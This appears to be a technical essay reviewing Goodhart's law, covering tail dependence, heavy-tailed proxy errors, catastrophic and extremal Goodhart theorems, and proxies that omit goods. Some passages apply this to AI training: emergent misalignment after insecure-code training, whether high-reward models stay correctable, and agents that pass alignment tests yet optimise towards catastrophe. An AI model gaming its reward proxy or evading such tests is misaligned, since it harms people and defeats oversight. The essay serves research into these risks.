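An essay of May 2026, *Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart*, uses people who reached the top of several fields to argue that some processes tie extremes together. Its main case is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a film star, a state governor and a property millionaire. The author supposes that the world has about 100,000 elite positions and hands them out at random among eight billion people. The expected number of people holding k of them is then

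Fᵏ / (k! Nᵏ⁻¹),

with F the number of positions and N the number of people. This gives roughly one person with two, a few millionths of a person with three, and about 10⁻¹¹ of a person with four. The author counts about 50 people with two, a dozen with three, and four or five with four, among them Benjamin Franklin and Leonardo da Vinci.

The proposed explanation is that success in one field makes it easier to enter the next. A documentary about bodybuilding made Schwarzenegger famous, his fame and physique got him *Conan the Barbarian* and then *The Terminator*, and his film career helped to make him governor. On this account, two outcomes tend to have different winners where the factors they share are weak, and the same winner where one extreme outcome helps to cause the other.

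The distinction is good, but the numbers do little to support it. Independence is much easier to reject than the correlated normal model that the essay sets out to challenge, and the author concedes in a note that the calculation is included only for contrast. An alternative model has ten fields with 10,000 elite positions each, and aptitudes that are jointly normal with the same correlation between every pair of fields. This model has no cascade, and its χ is zero, but a correlation of 0.4 still yields about two people who are elite in at least four fields, and 0.45 yields about seven. The essay claims that a common factor could explain the number of polymaths only if its correlation with success in every field approached 1, but 0.65 is enough in this model. That is well above the 0.19 that the essay cites for conscientiousness and job performance, but intelligence, health, inherited money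 and country of birth could all contribute to a common factor. The list of polymaths is therefore compatible with measures that diverge at the extremes. Being among the top 10,000 in four fields is also much easier than being first in any two.

Two of the essay's technical notes need correcting. One repeats the 1/n claim. Another says that two measures can have tail dependence only if each is heavy-tailed. This is wrong because χ depends only on the copula, so a Student-t pair with a χ of 0.63 keeps that value when each measure is transformed to be exactly normal. The same note correctly adds that heavy tails are not sufficient, since two independent heavy-tailed measures have no tail dependence. The extremes have to share a cause, or one has to cause the other.

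The author doesn't know which kind of process AI training is. Some evidence in the essay suggests that a model's dispositions change together. For example, when researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But the author recognises that finding traits that vary together under normal testing doesn't answer the question. The answer depends on whether a model with extremely high reward remains likely to accept correction from its developers as training pushes the reward higher. This is a conditional probability in the tail, like χ, and nobody has measured it in the cases that would matter most.

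Such probabilities are hard to measure anywhere because the relevant cases are rare. Suppose someone has 10,000 cases with a correlation of 0.9 and wants to know whether the normal or the Student-t copula describes them. Only ten cases are in the top 0.1% on the proxy. The normal copula predicts that four or five of them will also be in the top 0.1% on the true value, and the Student-t copula with 4 degrees of freedom predicts about six. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Yet with enough candidates and the same correlation, the Student-t copula leads to a shared winner more often than not, while the normal copula almost never does.

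## When does harder selection stop helping, or do harm?

With normally distributed errors, harder selection always raises the average true value of the accepted candidates. With other error distributions, that average can level off or fall, even when the correlation between proxy and true value is just as high. The outcome depends mainly on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

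### A rare large error

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000. For the other one, it is 10 units too high regardless of the true value, as might happen if a clerk mistyped a digit. The variance of the error is about 0.1, so the proxy's correlation with true value is still 0.95. The table compares this proxy with one that has the same correlation but normally distributed errors.

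| Threshold on the proxy | Share accepted, rare error | Average true value, rare error | Average true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 | 3.86 |

Among a million candidates, about 1,000 have the error, and practically all of them pass any of these thresholds. About 22,700 of the others score above 2, but only 1,350 score above 3 and 32 above 4. At a threshold of 4, 97% of the accepted candidates have the error, and the true values of those candidates average zero. The best threshold is about 2.4, which accepts roughly the top 0.9% and gives an average true value of about 2.4. Best-of-n selection has the same problem. The top scorer among 100 candidates has an expected true value of 2.27, but the top scorer among 1,000 has one of only 1.37, because a group of 1,000 will probably include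 at least one candidate with the error.

Above 10 the trend reverses. Everyone who scores that high has the error, and since it is the same size for all of them, the proxy ranks them correctly again. Candidates above 13 have an average true value of about 3.3, and the average keeps rising without limit as the cutoff increases. But only one candidate in 740,000 scores above 13, so a theorem about the limit can be true of this proxy and still mislead someone choosing from 10,000 candidates.

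### Why the tail matters

If the error is independent of the true value, a candidate with true value v passes a threshold t with probability F̄(t − v), where F̄(x) is the probability that the error exceeds x. The distribution of true values among accepted candidates is therefore the original distribution with each value v weighted by F̄(t − v). A candidate with one more unit of true value needs one less unit of error to pass, and how much this raises its chance of passing depends on the tail of the error distribution.

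If errors are standard normal, fewer than 1% of those above 4 are also above 5. A candidate who needs an error above 4 to pass is therefore about 110 times as likely to pass as one who needs an error above 5. This factor grows without limit as the threshold rises, so stronger selection increasingly favours high true values.

For an exponential error, the factor is constant, so selection shifts the distribution of true values by the same amount however high the threshold is. If the true value is normal and an exponential error gives a correlation of 0.9, the average true value of those selected never rises more than about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean.

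The factor shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises if the error has a heavier tail. Suppose F̄(x) falls as 1/x³. A candidate who needs an error of 4 is then about twice as likely to pass as one who needs 5, but a candidate who needs 99 is only 3% more likely to pass than one who needs 100. At thresholds this high, a candidate's merit hardly affects whether they pass.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) approach the same point in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* by asking how a candidate is most likely to reach a high score. For a score of 10, if V and X are both standard normal, five units from each is about 70 billion times as likely as ten from one and none from the other, so high scorers have a good deal of both. If both densities fall as exp(−√x), ten units from one source is nearly four times as likely as five from each. High scores then come almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from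 error. Exponential densities are the dividing line between these cases, because they make every split of the ten units equally likely.

With the heavier tails, the outcome depends strongly on the relative scales of the true value V and the error X. If V and X have the same distribution, half of high scorers get there through high true value and half through large error. But if V has the same exp(−√x) shape on half the scale, so that its 99th percentile is half that of X, the share who get there through true value falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

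Management researchers had found this effect some years earlier. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates a population of 50 firms. Each firm has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal chances, and its performance is its skill plus luck, both of which stay fixed for its lifetime. In every period, the worst 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. When luck is normally distributed, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows the Cauchy distribution from the previous section (a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom), the proportion rises at first and then falls back close to one half. In this case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

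A calculation with fixed thresholds shows why. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, two thirds of the firms that perform above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those that perform above 10 are. If luck is normally distributed, 98% of the firms that perform above 4 are skilled.

The decline disappears in the same simulation if firms draw new luck every period. A firm then has to pass many separate tests, none of which requires an extreme score, and the proportion of skilled firms rises steadily under either distribution. So heavy-tailed luck causes the decline when it persists from one round of selection to the next. It persists completely when someone applies stricter and stricter cutoffs to a single set of scores.

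### Two theorems about independent errors

Thomas and Kwa proved general versions of these results in a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and *Catastrophic Goodhart* restates them. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the true value has a finite mean.

The favourable theorem requires that F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) goes to zero as t grows, and that the true value has no upper bound. The average true value of candidates above the threshold then rises without limit as the threshold rises, whatever the tail of the true value looks like. Normal errors meet the condition on F̄, and so do errors with a fixed maximum.

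The proof takes any level c and compares candidates whose true value is below c with those above c + 1. To pass the threshold, anyone in the lower group needs an error at least one unit larger than anyone in the upper group does. The upper group may be a tiny share of the population, but that share is fixed, while its advantage in passing grows without limit as the threshold rises. Eventually almost no accepted candidates come from the lower group. The few who do can't lower the average much, because selection favours the better candidates within that group too. The average true value of accepted candidates therefore ends up above c, and because this holds for any c, the average grows without limit.

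The condition is stricter than a light tail, since an exponential error is light-tailed yet produces a plateau. The tail has to shrink faster than every exponential, and fairly smoothly. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* warns that if the tail falls in large jumps, the average true value may not settle towards any limit. For example, if errors come only in sizes of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each much rarer than the last, the rise and collapse that the rare error produces in the table may repeat at every step.

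The unfavourable theorem has two conditions on the tails. The error must be subexponential, which means that the ratio

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x)

approaches 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors. In other words, when the sum of two errors is very large, it is because one of them is very large. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Power laws qualify, as do the log-normal distribution and tails that fall as exp(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1. The true value must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If F̄_V(t) is the chance that the true value exceeds t, then

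tᵖ F̄_V(t) / F̄(t)

must go to zero for some p greater than 1. Under these conditions, the average true value of candidates above t returns to the average of the whole population as t grows. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. The name means only that very strong selection achieves nothing, so the chooser might as well have picked at random.

The proof divides candidates into four ranges by true value. The boundaries depend on a quantity h that grows slowly as the threshold t rises. In the proof's illustration, t is 25 and h is 4.

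- Between −4 and 4 lie nearly all candidates. They need errors of between 21 and 29 to pass. In the limit the tail is so flat over a range of this kind that they all have nearly the same chance, and selection leaves their distribution as it was.
- Below −4 there are few candidates, and they need even larger errors.
- Between 4 and 21 a candidate needs both a fairly high true value and a fairly large error. With subexponential errors this combination is much less likely than an ordinary true value and one huge error.
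- Above 21 the true value does most of the work by itself. Because the true value has the lighter tail, such candidates become vanishingly rare among those accepted.

The last range is why p has to exceed 1. A candidate with a true value near t adds about t to the total, so even a few of them could raise the average. Their share has to shrink faster than 1/t for that contribution to disappear.

For power laws, where F̄_V(t) falls as t⁻ᵃ and F̄(t) falls as t⁻ᵇ, the condition is that a exceeds b by more than 1. If a exceeds b by less than 1, nearly every accepted candidate still gets in because of error, but the rare exceptions have such high true values that the average true value of accepted candidates rises without limit. If the true value has the heavier tail by a large enough margin, the theorem applies with V and X exchanged. The average error among accepted candidates then returns to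 its ordinary level, and the top scores reflect high true values.

### When the true value has a maximum

Some true values have a maximum. A student, for instance, can't know more than the whole syllabus. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this case with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that is always positive.

With an exponential error, the average true value rises until the threshold reaches 1 and then stays constant. Above that point, every accepted candidate needs some error to pass. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so however much error a candidate needed, its actual error exceeds that by the same amount on average. Among accepted candidates, the proxy score therefore carries no further information about true value, and the correlation between them is zero.

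With a power-law error, whose density falls as x^(−β), the average rises and then declines towards 1/2, the average without any selection. The correlation among accepted candidates becomes negative on the way. A candidate with true value v that passes a high threshold m has an expected proxy score of

m + (m − v)/(β − 2).

The second term is the average excess over the threshold, which is larger for candidates that needed more error to pass. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 10, accepted candidates with a true value of 1 score 16 on average, while those with a true value of 0 score slightly higher, at 16.7. For small errors and β near 4, the correlation among accepted candidates can fall to about −1/2 before it returns to zero.

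The table shows results from both models for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, with β set to 3.5 as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots.

| Group selected on the proxy | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top millionth | 0.86 | 0.51 |

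When selection keeps at least the top 10%, the proxy with power-law error performs better than the one with exponential error. The two errors have the same variance, but the power law concentrates more of it in a few extreme cases, so most scores are more accurate. Someone who tested both proxies under mild selection would therefore choose the wrong one for strong selection, where the extreme errors do more harm.

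El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb from this model, that selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. They put this threshold at 49% for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the rule held generally, almost every competitive examination would be far too selective.

The rule applies only when the errors are independent, the true value has a maximum, and the error has a tail at least as heavy as an exponential. Even then it gives only a rough order of magnitude. In the table, narrowing the selection from the top 50% to the top 10% raises the average true value under both kinds of error. The plateau begins at the top 14%, and the peak for the power law is near the top 10%. Part of the discrepancy comes from a mistake in the paper, which takes the variance of a uniform distribution between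 0 and 1 to be 1 instead of 1/12. In the rare-error example, the rule gives a cutoff of the top 32%, while the best cutoff is the top 0.9%. With normal errors, there is no point at which to stop narrowing the selection.

The rule also fails in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own cases, as they point out. When true value and error both follow power laws, the effect of harder selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true value does, the correlation among accepted candidates approaches 1 as selection gets harder. If the error does, the proxy eventually becomes harmful, but this can require extremely hard selection. In their example, the density of the true value falls as x⁻⁷, that of the error falls as x^(−3.5), and the ratio of the two standard deviations is 1/256. Harm begins only around the top 1 in 4 million, whereas the rule would predict it near the top 1 in 256.

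Their theorem for this case needs a correction. It gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail, based on the claim that a constant in the formula is positive. But that constant is negative when the two exponents differ by less than 1, which makes the correlation positive. This agrees with Thomas and Kwa's finding that the average true value keeps rising when the exponents are that close.

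The last kind of error they consider is log-normal. They could not solve this case analytically, but their numerical calculations suggest that the average true value rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level than before. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to 1/2, because the log-normal distribution is subexponential and the true value has a maximum, so the unfavourable theorem applies.

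### Errors that depend on the true value

In the cases so far, harder selection has never done worse on average than a random choice. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that this holds whenever the proxy's error is independent of the true value. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes a threshold t if its true value is at least t − x, and requiring a minimum true value can't lower the average. Since this holds for every x, it holds for all accepted candidates together. Harder selection may still do much worse than milder selection.

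If the error depends on the true value, selection can be worse than a random choice, even when the proxy is unbiased for every candidate. Let the true value V be standard normal. Candidates with positive V have no error. For those with negative V, the error is equally likely to be exp(V²) or −exp(V²). The worst candidates then have the most extreme scores in both directions, and selection keeps only those at the top. About one candidate in 470 scores above 1,000, and the average true value of this group is −2.9. As the threshold rises, the average falls without limit. The same appendix shows that a similar construction works for any distribution of true values with a finite mean and no lower bound.

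One might blame the enormous errors in that example, since their variance grows rapidly as the true value gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this isn't necessary. In their worst case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, and only the thickness of its tail changes. True values run from 0 downwards, with an exponential distribution. The density of the error falls as x^(−β), with

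β = 4 + 1/(1 − v),

so the exponent is 5 for the best candidates and approaches 4 for the worst. This small difference is enough to send the average true value of the accepted candidates to minus infinity. Very strong selection finds the candidates whose errors have the thickest tail, and in this case those are the worst ones. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad candidates would not reveal the problem.

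Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case with more moderate results. The true value is exponential with a mean of 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x, for a candidate with true value v, is

exp(−v((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets the thickness of the tail. Candidates with low true values are much more likely to have large errors. Averaged over all candidates, the density of the error is a power law that falls as x^(−b). Among candidates above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), which goes to zero, the lowest value possible. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, it is 0.0001 if b is 3 and 0.000001 if b is 4.

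A larger b means a lighter tail, so in this model lighter-tailed error does more damage, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the way error and true value are linked can matter as much as the tails do. That seems right, but the model doesn't show that lighter tails are generally worse under dependence. Because b controls both the tail and the strength of the link, their effects can't be separated.

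They also conclude that dependence makes no qualitative difference when true value and error are both light-tailed. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case, in which any dependence is linear. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a counterexample to the broader claim. In it, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. At every true value, the proxy is unbiased and the error is light-tailed.

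If every candidate had the variance-4 error, the average true value would rise without limit, at about one fifth of the threshold. If the proxy is instead perfectly accurate for everyone outside the middle range, the average is bounded. An exceptional candidate with a true value of 5 then scores exactly 5, while mediocre candidates can still reach high scores through error, and at high thresholds they greatly outnumber the exceptional ones. The footnote gives the limit of the average true value as 0, but it is 1. Mediocre candidates with true values nearest 1 need the least error to pass the threshold, and with a normal error this advantage grows with the threshold until they make up nearly the whole selected group. The argument still holds, because the average is still bounded. Selection with light-tailed independent errors works partly because the best candidates get lucky too, which they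 can't do when the proxy is noisy only for ordinary candidates.

### Weak, strong, benign and catastrophic

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law differ between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define them by the correlation between proxy and true value among accepted candidates, calling the law weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the average true value, calling the law weak if the average stays below some level short of the maximum and strong if it goes to the minimum. They put the normal case in a separate "benign" category.

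| True value and error | Average true value under very strong selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform value, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform value, independent power-law error | Returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential value, larger errors at low values | Goes to the minimum | Not covered | Strong |
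| Worst case with thicker tails at low values | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

The third row is the most likely to confuse, because the same case counts as strong under the 2024 definitions and weak under the 2025 ones. It is also an instance of catastrophic Goodhart. A claim that a proxy is subject to the strong form of Goodhart's law could therefore mean either that hard selection is useless or that it is disastrous. The definitions based on average true value are more informative for choosing candidates, because the correlation within a selected group can mislead, as in Berkson's paradox.

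### How plausible is independent error?

The theorems with the clearest conclusions all assume independence, and this is their weakest point. A reviewer commenting under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praises the use of real mathematics but calls the assumption implausible. The reviewer worries that a proxy that works in ordinary circumstances may have no relation to the true value, or a negative one, in others. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal is superhumanly clever manipulation. Errors like these don't resemble random noise added to the true value.

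Thomas and Kwa concede much of this. They have in mind a search through possible plans for making AI safe, in which a human rates each plan and the highest-rated one is chosen. They expect ambitious or complicated plans to have both a wider range of true values and larger rating errors, which would violate independence. Dependence could also help, because some very good plans may be easy to check, as a formal proof is. They add that training an AI system differs from drawing candidates at random and keeping those above a threshold.

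They also mention that the error X could be an artificial quantity, since it is just the difference between the proxy and the true value, although they find it fairly natural to single out. The concern still matters in practice, because replacing a proxy with its logarithm changes every error, and possibly the tail of the error distribution, but doesn't change the ranking of candidates. The tail of the error predicts the result of selection only on a scale where the error is at least roughly independent of the true value.

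*Catastrophic Goodhart* repeats that independence seems to fail in practice, and notes that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the theorems false. The paper treats it as a possible sign of dependence when strong selection lowers the quality of an AI system's outputs even though the scores appear light-tailed, because that shouldn't happen under independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe one way dependence could arise. In their simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds and adjusts each recommendation according to the user's response. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has shown. The candidates are 100,000 versions of the algorithm that differ in how sharply they adjust. The proxy is an estimate of the user's satisfaction that wrongly assumes taste drifts slowly. Across all versions, proxy and true satisfaction have a correlation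 of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the best version has a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows how a single wrong assumption in a proxy can produce large errors for particular candidates, even without random noise.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can never state their intentions exactly or train a system that fully meets the stated objective, so some error is inevitable. In their view, the conditions for a good outcome are narrow, harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

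The claim about the default goes beyond the theorems. Strong selection is worse than a random choice only if bad candidates are especially prone to large overestimates, which is also a specific condition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that strong selection can be worse, but they don't show how often it is. That depends on the proxy and on where the candidates come from.

The claim about the breaking point is much better supported, at least for a chooser who has only ordinary test data. In this section's first example, the breaking point depends on an error that affects one candidate in 1,000. Someone who checked the proxy against the true value for 500 randomly chosen candidates would miss that error about six times in ten. They would then measure a perfect correlation and have no reason to stop at a threshold of 2.4.

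## What happens when the relation itself changes at the extreme?

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy's usual relation to the true value holds only over the ordinary range of scores, so selecting strongly on the proxy can mislead even without random error. Garrabrant argues in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that patterns tend to break at simple boundaries, and that a cutoff at very high proxy scores is one such boundary. Few ordinary cases score above it, so those that do can all have low true values without noticeably weakening the correlation.

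Robert Wadlow, Garrabrant's example from basketball, stood almost 13 standard deviations above the average American man. A normal distribution would produce such a height about once in 10³⁶ people, so the causes of ordinary variation in height do not explain his. He was that tall because of a pituitary disorder, which also left him with little feeling in his legs and feet. Data on ordinary men, or even on seven-footers, would not have revealed this effect.

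Garrabrant's other example is the taste for sugar. Humans evolved it when food contained little sugar and eating more sugar went with better nutrition and survival. People who can now have as much as they like eat too much and become less healthy. An early human who came across a tray of doughnuts would have done well to eat them, so the taste was a good guide over the amounts then available. It fails now because pursuing the proxy, sugar, has itself taken people far beyond those amounts, whereas plenty of other rules fail because conditions change for unrelated reasons.

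### A bent curve and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In model insufficiency, the same relation holds throughout, but the chooser has approximated it with a model that is too simple. In their example, a machine learning system fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then moves towards regions where those terms matter.

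Suppose the proxy U is standard normal and the true value is V = U − 0.03U³, with no noise. The correlation between them is 0.997. The best-fitting straight line is V = 0.91U, and it is within 0.06 of the true value for proxy scores between −2 and 2. But V peaks at 2.2 when U is 3.3, a score that only about one candidate in 2,300 exceeds. At U = 5, the line predicts 4.55 and the true value is 1.25. At U = 6, which about one candidate in a billion exceeds, the true value is −0.48, which is below average.

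In a change of regime, the relation differs between regions, so a chooser who has learned it correctly in one region can be wrong in another. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that under-read wind speeds above their design limits, which changes the relation between measured speed and damage. They also mention that the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects.

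A simple model sets the true value V to U + x when the proxy score U is at most a, and to U + y when it is higher. If a is 3, x is 0 and y is −2, a candidate that scores 2.9 has a true value of 2.9, while one that scores 4 has a true value of only 2. The proxy ranks candidates correctly on each side of the break, and can misrank two candidates only if they are on opposite sides.

Wadlow's height fits the second case, and the taste for sugar probably fits the first. In the first case, a chooser with precise enough data from the ordinary range could detect the cubic term in V = U − 0.03U³ in advance, because the same formula applies everywhere. In the second, data from below the break (a) contain no information about y, so the chooser needs cases from above the break or a theory of what produces the scores.

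When the relation changes at the extreme, true values can turn out higher than predicted. For example, if instruments under-read the wind at some potential turbine sites, those sites are even better than they look. But if the proxy stops carrying information at the extreme, the candidates there have only an average true value, far below what the ordinary relation predicted.

### A boundary on what is possible

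Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example. It starts with two correlated, jointly normal measures and keeps only the points within some distance of the centre. Take ρ = 0.8 and a distance of 5, so that every possible candidate satisfies

U² + V² ≤ 25.

Without the boundary, candidates with proxy score U have an average true value V of 0.8U. The line V = 0.8U meets the circle where U²(1 + 0.64) = 25, at U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. At higher proxy scores, no candidate can have a true value as high as 0.8U.

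| Proxy score | Average true value without the boundary | Highest true value possible | Average true value with the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The average true value peaks at about 2.7 when the proxy score is near 3.65. The peak comes a little before the line reaches the circle, because at that score the circle already excludes the candidates who would have had the highest true values. The highest possible proxy score is 5, and a candidate who reaches it must have a true value of exactly 0, the population average.

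In best-of-n selection, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates is typically near the peak. The top scorer among a million has a proxy score of about 4.2 and an average true value of about 2.4. Among a billion, the proxy score rises to about 4.6 and the average true value falls to about 1.7. Without the boundary, the top scorer among a million would have had an average true value of 3.9.

These effects barely show in ordinary data. The boundary excludes about one case in 5,000 and lowers the correlation by less than 0.001. In the original normal distribution, about one case in 21,000 scores above 3.9, and the boundary reduces that share to about one in 80,000.

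In Lewis's picture, a larger pool of candidates reaches larger ellipses, but the circle that limits what is possible stays fixed. Its shape also matters. If the limit followed one of the ellipses, the average true value would remain 0.8 times the proxy score right up to the edge, and selecting harder would never do harm. Selecting harder does harm with a circular limit because near the edge, more of one quantity means less of the other, although the two rise together everywhere else.

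### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose someone checks n ordinary cases, drawn at random, and finds that the proxy works in all of them. If it fails in a fraction p of the population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, then, 10,000 successful checks still leave room for a failing region that contains 0.03% of cases.

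A selector can easily reach a region of that size. If the failing cases also have the highest proxy scores, best-of-n selection chooses one whenever the pool contains one. If the region has probability 3/n, there is only a 5% chance that n checks will all miss it. But even if they do, there is a 95% chance that the winner in a new pool of n candidates will come from that region, and with a pool ten times larger this is practically certain. In the example with the circle, a sample of 10,000 would contain nobody above 3.9 about 88% of the time, while the winner among a million would almost certainly be above 3.9.

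The figure of 3/n is the largest value of p consistent with the data, but it is not evidence that such a region exists. It applies only if the selector draws candidates from the same population as the checks. A search that builds its own candidates can reach states that random sampling would almost never produce, and even a very small p then offers little protection.

A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere is much safer than one that is exactly right almost everywhere. Suppose that U never differs from V by more than ε for any possible candidate. Let c again be the candidate with the highest proxy score, and b the one that is truly best. Then

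V_c ≥ U_c − ε ≥ U_b − ε ≥ V_b − 2ε.

If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, someone who picks the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε in true value, however many options they choose from. Extremal Goodhart therefore requires large errors on some options, and a test of average accuracy can't rule those out.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that such a test excludes little. In their model, researchers accept an AI agent if its values disagree with human values in at most a given fraction of possible states. The accepted agent then optimises the world for its own values. Cross and colleagues call those values catastrophic if increasingly strong optimisation for them drives human value to its minimum, whatever the method.

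One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible states. People value these states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 disagrees with people about only one state in four. It will still cause the crash, because it values that state most. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so such an agent would pass even a test that tolerated disagreement in one state per million. When states vary continuously, no tolerance above zero is strict enough, because a proxy can match the true value function everywhere except for a spike at the point with the lowest true value, tall enough to be the proxy's maximum and thin enough to pass the test.

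These results prove only that such proxies can exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict. Estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, which is not part of their model. A spike at the worst possible state would also be an odd coincidence, so expecting trouble in practice requires some reason why the highest proxy scores should go with low true values.

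### Omitted goods and shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, such as the quality of discussion on a website or the diversity of its content. People want more of each attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, perhaps because the others are hard to measure, and an AI system changes the world step by step to raise the proxy.

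Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. The system lowers the omitted attributes only to free resources, since its score doesn't depend on them.

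Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. For a worked example, suppose that the two attributes in the proxy start at 2 each and the two omitted ones at 6 each, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system uses up spare resources before it takes any from the omitted attributes.

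| Proxy score | Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 19.5 |
| 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 13.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 18.6 |
| 14.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true value, because the measured attributes are scarce and resources add more value there than anywhere else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value an attribute adds per unit of resources its sensitivity. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which falls as the attribute grows. Once all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further gain in the proxy lowers true value. Most of the loss comes at the very end. True value falls by almost two units over the last 1% of the proxy score, as much as it fell between scores of 13 and 13.9.

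Here the fall stops at 14.1 because the omitted attributes can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases with lower floors. It concerns the set of states that have a true value of at least u and are within the resource limit, ignoring the floors. If this set is compact (roughly, it doesn't extend forever in any direction) for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. Compactness usually results from diminishing returns. When each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, trade-offs that were once worthwhile stop being so, and under some further technical assumptions this guarantees compactness.

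### What weakens the conclusion

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that the floors on features matter a great deal. In its example, the true value is x + y, where x and y might be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone, and maximising it drives x to 4.25 and y to 0. If both features start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty falls to zero.

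If y can fall as low as −10, maximising x leads to x = 4.32 and a true value of about −5.7, so the proxy gains 0.07 while the true value falls by ten units. The second theorem covers cases like this, but it does not establish whether real floors are this low, which is an empirical question.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true value function with a minimum, even though a proxy can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Replacing x + y with a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 removes compactness without changing how states rank or what the optimiser does. A condition that depends on the choice of scale is a poor explanation of the failure.

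His replacement, Actual Balance, uses only the ranking of states. It requires that at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that reducing this feature to its minimum would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever happened to everything else. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy completely makes things worse than doing nothing. In Neth's example, the condition holds when both features start at 3 but fails when they start at 2.

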